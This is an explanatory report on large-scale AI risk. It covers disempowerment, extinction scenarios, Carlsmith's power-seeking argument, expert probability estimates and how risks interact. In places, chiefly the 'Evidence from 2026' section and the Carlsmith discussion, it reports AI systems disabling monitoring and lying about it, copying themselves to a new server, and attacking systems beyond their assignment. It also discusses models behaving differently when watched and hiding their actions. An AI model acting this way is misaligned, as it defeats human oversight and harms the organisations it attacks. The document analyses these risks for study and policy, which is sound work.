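*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The researchers searched for exchanges that could distort a person's beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but they became more common over time, and users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study can't show what people did afterwards, and relying on a chatbot for personal messages doesn't in itself change how institutions work. The link to gradual disempowerment is a hypothesis about competition. If teams of people and AI outperform people working alone, and the AI's output doesn't reflect its users' values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want.

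Measures of institutions are less developed. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how far the economy, culture and government still rely on people. Labour's share of national income is one possible measure, though it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Boudreaux would track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles.

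If officials override 8% of an AI system's recommendations one year and 2% the next, the system may have improved, or the officials may have stopped checking. A ministry could find out which by inserting recommendations with known errors and counting how many the officials catch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone. Until they have one, a government could measure a fall in human involvement without knowing how much of that fall is safe.

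## Human extinction

Researchers often use the term "existential risk" for both human extinction and people's loss of influence over governments and companies. People who lose that influence could still live long and comfortable lives, so it matters which outcome an argument or a probability is about.

### Catastrophe, extinction and existential catastrophe

A **global catastrophe** does enormous harm across much of the world but leaves survivors who can recover. Grey and Segerie give the example of the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people. An **existential catastrophe** is either **extinction**, which leaves no survivors, or the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term prospects.

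A disease that killed 99.99% of people would be the worst catastrophe in history, but more than 800,000 people would survive it. It would be an existential catastrophe only if their descendants could never rebuild. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might kill few people and still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have permanently lost its chance of a better future.

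Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in a risk assessment by the RAND Corporation, use "existential risk" to mean only extinction, while others use it more broadly. Two people could therefore agree about what is likely to happen and still report different levels of existential risk.

### Routes to extinction

Most of the proposed routes involve loss of control, engineered diseases or war.

Loss of control could begin with a goal that differs slightly from the one the developers wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. This is harmless in a game, but a far more capable system with a mistaken goal would have reasons to prevent people from switching it off and to acquire money, computers and influence, which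 help with almost any goal. If it succeeded on a large enough scale, people might be unable to correct it.

An AI that controlled farmland, water and energy could destroy what people need to live while pursuing some other goal, without any hostility toward them. Humans drove the dodo extinct in a similar way. Sailors and settlers on Mauritius did not set out to exterminate it, but they cleared its forests, and the pigs and rats they brought ate its eggs.

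Bengio and colleagues explain that for people to lose control of an AI system, it must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them against people's intentions, and work in a setting where it can do damage. A chatbot that answers questions about shoe sizes has far fewer opportunities to do damage than an agent that can rent computers and move money.

People could use AI to engineer diseases, or an AI that had escaped control could engineer them itself. Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, warned that tools for planning experiments could reduce the time and expertise needed for destructive work, Mediafax reports. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

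AI could make war more likely, for example by putting governments under pressure to strike first. It could also make war more destructive by speeding up the development of weapons. Researchers at RAND have examined whether a nuclear war, which would be a global catastrophe, could also kill everyone.

### RAND's study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he, an engineer and a mathematician started from this hypothesis and tried to disprove it.

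The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, or even a disaster that left a few thousand people alive, because a group that small could eventually revive the species. This standard is demanding, since a disaster that left 5,000 survivors from a world population of about 8.2 billion would not meet it, despite killing 99.99994% of humanity.

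The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear states, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the radiation and the cold that followed. The team could not rule out extinction from disease. They thought that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal, although an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They found that ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but that a deliberate, hidden effort to release much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

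Vermeer and his colleagues also identified four things that an AI would need in order to succeed:

- an objective that involves causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

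They concluded that an AI missing any one of these would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), extinction is unlikely at present, but AI could still cause considerable devastation if people gave it enough access and authority.

The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with specific obstacles, but it gives no probability and covers only three threats that people already know about. Requiring an objective to cause extinction also seems too strict, since the settlers on Mauritius had no such objective. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from Existential Risk Observatory, which works on these risks, mainly argues that an AI would have no deadline if people had permanently lost control. A community that survived the first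 disaster by isolating itself might not survive the next thousand years. That is correct, but it assumes the permanent loss of control that most of the argument is about.

### Carlsmith's argument

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then a researcher at the large American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument that humans could lose control of AI into six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

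Carlsmith contrasts capable AI systems that have the wrong goals with ordinary accidents. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but such a system might also try to evade the people containing it.

He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
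| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

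The result is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The argument ends with people permanently losing power, which they might survive, so neither figure is a probability of extinction. An AI could remove humanity from power by killing everyone, but Carlsmith points out that it could also gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services.

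Because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of the premises, changing one of them changes the result in proportion. Someone who thinks progress since 2021 has made the systems certain to arrive can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%. Doubling the probability that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, gives 10.3%. Someone who thinks humanity would almost always contain the damage might cut the fifth premise from 40% to 10%, which gives 1.3%.

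Changing all six probabilities at once has a much larger effect. The result would be about 1% if every premise had a probability of 46%, and about 40% if every premise had a probability of 86%. Carlsmith got roughly the same range when he tried low and high values for his premises. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

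### Objections to the premises

Carlsmith raises many of the best objections himself.

Systems this capable might not arrive by 2070. Surveys of AI researchers support either an earlier or a later date, depending on the question. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the same chance of being able to automate every occupation at 2098. The group does not know why the answers are 56 years apart. Carlsmith's premise requires less than either milestone, because his systems need to excel only at some tasks that confer power.

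Companies may also not need systems that plan. A company could use one program to forecast sales, another to write code and a third to check it, with none of them pursuing a long-term goal. Carlsmith put a 20% chance on the incentives to build planning systems being weak. This objection has weakened since 2021, because developers have made agents a major focus of their work and customers want them.

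The premise about safety is harder to assess, because an AI doesn't need perfect goals to be safe in practice. A bank protects itself from dishonest clerks by limiting how much each one can withdraw, checking the accounts and dismissing anyone who steals. Developers can likewise limit what a system may do, monitor it, and train it not to seek power. But these safeguards work less well if the system behaves differently when someone is watching. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes in its version of the argument the precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models are starting to show this ability reliably in experiments.

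A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and companies would have strong reasons to act before their products did that much harm. Smaller failures would probably come first and serve as warnings. Customers would leave, courts would award compensation, and governments could ban the most dangerous systems. This objection holds only if all the important developers heed the warnings. If safer systems cost more or work less well, a reckless company could gain by ignoring the warnings.

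The step from great damage to permanent loss of power is probably the most doubtful. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 16 times his threshold for such damage, yet the pandemic did not come close to removing humanity from power. People would also have AI of their own to defend them, and several misaligned systems might get in one another's way. Unlike a virus, however, a misaligned AI could study countermeasures and plan around them. Much would depend on how quickly AI improved itself, because countermeasures take time to organise.

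Some people doubt that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe. If the AI systems that took over were conscious and happy, or treated people well, the future could still be good. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but he thinks people should choose it deliberately. He puts the probability that losing power would be a catastrophe at 95%. He had thought about this number less than his others, and it also matters least to his overall estimate. Cutting it to 50% would lower that estimate only from 5.1% to 2.7%.

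### The trouble with multiplying

Some critics object to the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, as well as to the numbers used. People are reluctant to call any uncertain claim more than 90% likely, so an argument tends to look weaker the more steps it has. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and 20 steps give 12%, even if the extra steps come only from dividing the same story into smaller pieces.

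People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, the developers' safety measures have failed and governments have missed or mishandled the warnings. Somebody who pictures today's world when estimating the probability of the next step will probably estimate too low. A catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, so Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for cases that the premises leave out.

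Carlsmith tried to check his result with only three premises: the systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than tempting but unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to his original estimate. This is weak confirmation, because he chose both sets of numbers and concedes that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

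Using fewer steps can mislead in the opposite direction. A single vivid story about a machine takeover may seem likely because readers can overlook how many things have to go wrong. Multiplying the probabilities is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling who is right. If one person's estimate is 1% and the other's is 40%, they can compare their estimates for each step and may find that they differ mainly on whether governments would respond in time.

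### What forecasters, researchers and insiders estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Some participants were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a figure that also appears in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and could earn money by persuading others, but the two groups' estimates barely converged.

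AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a few large answers can pull it up. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

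Individual estimates drew much more attention that month. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

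Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", though he gave no number. Other people's estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, as saying such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

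| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 answers | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power | No deadline | 10% (median) |
| Carlsmith, 2022 revision | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | More than 10% |
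| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction from AI | Within a decade | More than 10% |

Three of the five estimates are around 10% or higher, but they agree less than they seem to because they cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's is the most alarming because it covers the narrowest outcome and the shortest period. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas 3% between 2022 and 2100 is about 0.04% a year. The risk may vary from year to year, but these averages show roughly how far apart the two estimates are.

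### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can change survey estimates of extinction risk. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked different respondents different versions of the question. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction or a severe loss of human power from AI in general, and 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Mentioning control may have made the danger easier to picture.

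Press reports introduce further changes. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's period as "within the next decade" in the article but "this decade" in the summary above it, which would end several years sooner. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports a figure from the researcher Nikola Jurkovic under a headline that could refer to extinction, infrastructure collapse or something milder.

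Selection bias may also have skewed the result. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues, and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the result is too high. In the extreme case that the other 90% would have averaged 2%, the overall average would be less than 4%. The survey probably also under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to, and nobody knows whether they would have raised or lowered the average.

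Individuals named in discussions of extinction risk are a highly selected group. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to work on preventing it, and journalists are more likely to quote them. Carlsmith acknowledged that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it. A different choice of experts can give a different impression. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of the five experts said no.

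The most basic problem with forecasts of human extinction is that nobody has a record of getting them right. A weather forecaster who says "10% chance of rain" on 1,000 days can count how many of them were wet. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, no one would be left to score the forecasts. A forecaster's record on other questions helps only a little. In 2022, both groups in the tournament gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI improves, but it doesn't show that they also underestimated the danger.

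Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thinks the discussion of extinction too often lacks quantifiable evidence. Mediafax reports that she contrasts it with concrete technical dangers that need rigorous evaluation. She is especially worried about AI in nuclear operations, where an unreliable model could cause catastrophic failures. Her criticism is strong because engineers in dangerous industries test for safety instead of relying on experts' gut feelings. To assess a reactor, they test its parts, estimate how often each one fails and work out what happens when several fail together. Nobody has done anything comparable for extinction by AI. A government that focuses on an unmeasurable danger may also neglect a faulty system that is about to be installed in a control room.

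Her argument shows that the estimates are unreliable, but not that the true risk is small. Without a measurement, it could be 0.01% or 20%. The case for precautions also doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% implies an expected loss of about 31 million lives (0.0038 × 8.2 billion), without counting future generations. The exact figure matters more for deciding how much to give up for safety. Vermeer, for instance, opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. But he supports safety research, pandemic monitoring and cutting nuclear arsenals, all of which would be worthwhile for other reasons.

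### Evidence from 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. In laboratory tests, models disabled simulated monitoring and made false statements about it afterwards. One copied what it took to be itself to a new server. But these were simple examples in artificial settings, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. A real loss of control would require a system to combine several such abilities over a long period. Bengio and colleagues said they could not predict when the risk would become significant, and warned that agents were improving quickly.

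The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made it harder to dismiss sustained, coordinated action by AI as a distant possibility. Insider.gr's summary of a Bloomberg article reports that other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic revealed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The incidents dated back to April and happened partly because Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

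In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that in a simulation, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, without anyone having asked it to (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so these are not rates for the product that customers use. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison does not support the hope that more capable models will automatically stay within their instructions.

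The same month, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is evidence that control is unreliable, but the company also found the problem and withheld the model from the public, and this kind of correction makes a catastrophe less likely.

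These events bear mainly on Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Some of the most experienced developers could not keep their models within bounds, even in tests they had designed. If that raised the premise's probability from 40% to 60%, his original estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.7%. However, the damage was a tiny fraction of a trillion dollars, and people regained control each time. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about whether such failures could grow until humanity permanently lost power.

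The incidents provide even less evidence about extinction. Of RAND's four requirements, they come closest to meeting concealment, since OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board while attacking Hugging Face. Nobody has reported that any of the models aimed to cause extinction or controlled the physical systems needed to carry it out. The models also could not have kept running without people. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, because people run the power stations, mine the fuel and repair the lines. Progress towards machines that could do all this work without people would be stronger evidence about the risk of extinction than another escape from a test environment.

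## How the risks affect one another

Large-scale AI risks can make one another more likely or more harmful. A government that leaves unemployment to one ministry and cyberattacks to another can miss these connections. A sensible measure against one risk can also increase another.

### Four relations

Several risks can share a cause without causing one another. If two companies cut their safety tests short in a race to release their models, criminals may find the models easier to misuse, and the companies may find them harder to control.

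One event can trigger another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of an authoritarian regime that uses AI to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. The attack would start a war if it made those weapons fire across a border. Grey and Segerie point out that misuse can also lead to misalignment, for instance if a saboteur corrupts a model's training.

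A condition can make a harm worse without causing it. Suppose a cyberattack contaminates a city's water, and the mayor warns residents in a video not to drink it. If they have already seen hundreds of fake videos of the mayor, some will ignore the warning, and more people will fall ill.

A measure against one risk can increase another. For example, a developer that lets only vetted customers use its best model keeps the model away from most criminals, but also gives itself and those customers an advantage over everyone else.

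The right remedy depends on how the risks are related. If a cyberattack on weapons would start a war, stopping the attack would prevent the war. But when two risks share a cause, stopping one does not remove the other. For example, stopping criminals from misusing a hastily tested model would not make the model any easier to control.

### Two disasters

Suppose two disasters, A and B, each have a 10% chance of happening in the next decade. If they are independent, the chance that both happen is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Now suppose that A raises the chance of B to 40%, while B still has a 10% chance if A doesn't happen. The chance of both is now 0.1 × 0.4 = 4%, and the overall chance of B is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 13%.

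| | Independent | A raises the chance of B to 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither happens | 81% | 81% |
| Only A happens | 9% | 6% |
| Only B happens | 9% | 9% |
| Both happen | 1% | 4% |

The chance of avoiding both disasters is the same whether or not they are linked. The link matters because two disasters together may do more than twice the damage of one, for example if A uses up the money and rescue workers needed to respond to B. If one disaster alone costs $1 trillion and both together cost $10 trillion, the link raises the expected loss from $280 billion to $550 billion.

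Assessing A and B separately would miss most of A's effect on B. One team could correctly estimate the chance of A at 10% and another the chance of B at 13%, but multiplying those figures would give a 1.3% chance of both, about a third of the true chance. The separate figures also don't show that preventing A would reduce the chance of B from 13% to 10%. If A and B tended to happen together only because of a common cause, preventing A alone would leave the chance of B at 13%.

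### Judging risks one at a time

Most AI developers still judge risks one at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies' safety frameworks tend to define when each risk is acceptable but often don't explain how to judge the total risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), companies should analyse each systemic risk and then decide whether each one and the overall risk are acceptable, but they choose how to combine the risks.

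Nuclear engineers have better tools for tracing how one failure leads to another. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a disaster, such as a meltdown, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Researchers have begun to adapt both to AI, but Ziosi and colleagues say this work is at an early stage, and there is little or no historical data for some of the worst risks.

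Adding up the risks also requires a common unit, and it is hard to measure money lost to cyberattacks, deaths from weapons and damage to public trust on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues note that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. A company that assesses only its own model will miss links between risks that involve other companies' products or politics.

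### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. **Decisive** risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that takes over factories and power stations to pursue a badly chosen goal. **Accumulative** risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society might have survived, causes a permanent collapse.

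Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but it doesn't require a collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The story takes place in 2040:

1. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible.
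2. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.
3. Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens so closely that many people keep their opinions to themselves.
4. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. A basic income falls short because of political obstacles and companies' resistance to the necessary taxes.
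5. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents.
6. The blackouts cause financial crashes and riots. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and AI systems in health care and communications begin to fail as well.
7. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh does not estimate its probability. The last step is the most doubtful. Civilisations have collapsed before, but humanity survived and built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of Covid-19 and its economic effects showed. But these connections also helped the world recover. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and by December people in Britain and the United States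 were receiving vaccines based on it.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity realistic and wants regulators to watch for critical thresholds, but she doesn't specify where they are. Without known thresholds, it would be hard to tell an accumulating catastrophe from a series of ordinary problems. Her hypothesis also allows for temporary recoveries, so a few good years would not refute it.

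The distinction is still useful because people often treat today's social harms and extinction as rival concerns. If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on job losses or disinformation also reduces existential risk. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses the distinction to argue that debates about AI safety should consider more of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

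### Research on interacting crises

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024), which studies global crises more broadly, argues that they arise when a fast-moving trigger combines with slow-moving stresses. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the blackout is such a trigger, and unemployment and distrust are slow-moving stresses. A polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems become entangled. For example, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine both pushed up food and energy prices.

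Lawrence and colleagues identify three ways crises can become linked: common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks between systems. Common stresses and domino effects correspond to the common causes and triggers described above. In a feedback, the systems affect each other. For instance, economic turmoil can bring nationalist governments to power, and if those governments cooperate less with other countries, the turmoil may get worse. None of the three covers protective measures that create new dangers.

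Szymanski, Lin and colleagues tried to quantify the links between global risks in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2013). They built a model from a World Economic Forum report in which experts had assessed each risk's likelihood and its influence on the others. Their model can be used to find the risks that would most destabilise the whole network, but only if the experts judged the links correctly.

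Research on interacting crises has had limited influence on the study of extinction. *Global systemic risk*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, notes that researchers typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* likewise finds few connections between research on interacting crises and research on worst-case outcomes.

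### From unemployment to catastrophe

Unemployment could lead to catastrophe if lost income made politics unstable, instability weakened institutions, and weaker institutions failed to stop a dangerous AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that every step in such a path needs its own evidence, because evidence for one step does not necessarily support the others.

Job loss usually reduces people's income, but governments can replace much of what they lose. American unemployment rose sharply in 2020, yet poverty fell by 2.6 percentage points that year, to 9.1%, on a measure that counts taxes and benefits. Congress had sent most households cheques and raised unemployment benefits. Similar support could interrupt the path from job loss to other risks at its first step, the loss of income. However, the 2020 support was temporary, and Congress borrowed the money for it.

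Grey and Segerie list social unrest among the possible effects of mass unemployment but do not test the claim. There is some evidence that job losses change how people vote. In 2017, Yann Algan and colleagues reported that European regions where unemployment rose more after the 2008 financial crisis had larger increases in votes for anti-establishment parties and larger falls in trust in political institutions. In 2021, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans whose work was more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right.

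But voting for a new party is a normal part of democracy, and unemployment can also make people passive. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. They found the villagers more resigned than rebellious. People had more free time but took less part in politics and borrowed fewer library books.

The kind of crisis may matter too. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average after financial crises, for example from 10% to 13%. They found no similar pattern after ordinary recessions. It is also uncertain how well any of these results apply to AI, because AI threatens many graduates and office workers, whereas industrial robots mainly replaced factory workers.

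Welfare benefits may reduce political anger as well as poverty. Thiemo Fetzer found that support for UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in British districts hit harder by benefit cuts after 2010.

Whether instability weakens institutions depends partly on how strong they were beforehand. In the early 1930s the United States and Germany both had extremely high unemployment, but only Germany became a dictatorship. Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke found that the Depression helped right-wing extremists most in countries with little experience of democracy. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975.

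Institutions can also weaken without a coup. In 2010, after a deep recession, the Hungarian party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which it used to replace the constitution. In 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary was no longer a full democracy. The recession was only one of several reasons for the party's victory, so this case shows that unemployment can lead to weaker institutions, but not that it usually does.

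There is least evidence that weaker institutions lead to poor oversight of AI, because governments have only recently begun to oversee it. Oversight requires a state that can recruit and pay specialists. In 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter of the EU's AI Code of Practice urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Political conflict has interrupted oversight in other fields. In January 2019, during a budget dispute, the FDA suspended routine inspections of American food factories.

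Unemployment might also improve oversight, because angry voters could demand stricter rules for AI companies. Even if oversight got worse, a catastrophe would still require someone to build a sufficiently dangerous system and the developer's own safeguards to fail. Countries could make worse oversight less likely to lead to catastrophe by not relying on a single regulator, so that evaluators elsewhere could still warn of the danger.

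Unemployment and catastrophe could also occur together without this political path. AI that could do most paid work would probably also be better at evading control, so the same advance could raise both risks. Unemployment benefits would not address this common cause.

### Long chains and many chains

A sceptic can object that a long chain of events is improbable even if each step is plausible. As an invented example, suppose that mass unemployment has already happened. There is a 50% chance that governments fail to replace the lost income, a 30% chance that this destabilises politics, a 20% chance that the instability seriously weakens institutions, and a 5% chance that the resulting gap in oversight leads to catastrophe. Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.15%, or about 1 in 670.

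Even if each chain of events is unlikely, many different chains could lead to the same outcome. Unemployment might contribute to a war, for example, or leave a government dependent on one AI company for its revenue. If there were 20 independent chains, each with a 0.15% chance of running to completion, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 3%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that blocking one step can reduce the risk from that chain, but that little can be inferred about the overall risk until someone has checked the other chains.

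The reply helps less if the chains tend to happen together. If all 20 always did, their combined probability would still be 0.15%, the same as for a single chain. Shared steps also make prevention easier. For example, a good benefits system could block every chain that begins with unemployed people losing their income. It is also easy to invent chains or count the same chain several times.

The most useful figure for policy is how much unemployment adds to the chance of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe had a 5% chance anyway, an independent chain of events leading from unemployment to catastrophe, with a 0.15% chance of occurring, would raise the total to about 5.1%. Nobody has measured the real figures, and the evidence above is too weak for a precise estimate.

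### Trade-offs between measures

The Code's examples of safety measures include giving only vetted users access to a model at first, or withholding its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the parameters can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. A developer can close a criminal's account, but this doesn't help if the criminal has already downloaded the parameters. However, restricting access can worsen concentration of power, which the Code also lists among the risks that companies should consider. Publishing the parameters reduces that risk by helping competitors, universities and small countries, but it also helps criminals.

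Risk managers sometimes accept an increase in one risk if it brings an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues cite this principle, known as "globally at least equivalent". It works well when both risks are measured in the same unit, as when a road barrier injures a few drivers but saves more from serious injury. It is much harder to apply when a measure lowers the chance of a biological attack but raises the chance that one company gains too much power.

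Some measures ease the trade-off. The Code calls for companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can then look for dangers without the company releasing the model to everyone. This reduces secrecy, but the company and its chosen customers keep their commercial or military advantage.

Regulation that reduces one risk can increase another. Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control for decisive risks, including international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. She proposes combining the two, but a central authority strong enough to stop a dangerous project could also protect a favoured company or government from competition. A network would be harder for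 one group to capture, but it might take too long to agree on an emergency response.

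## Why testing, liability and insurance work less well

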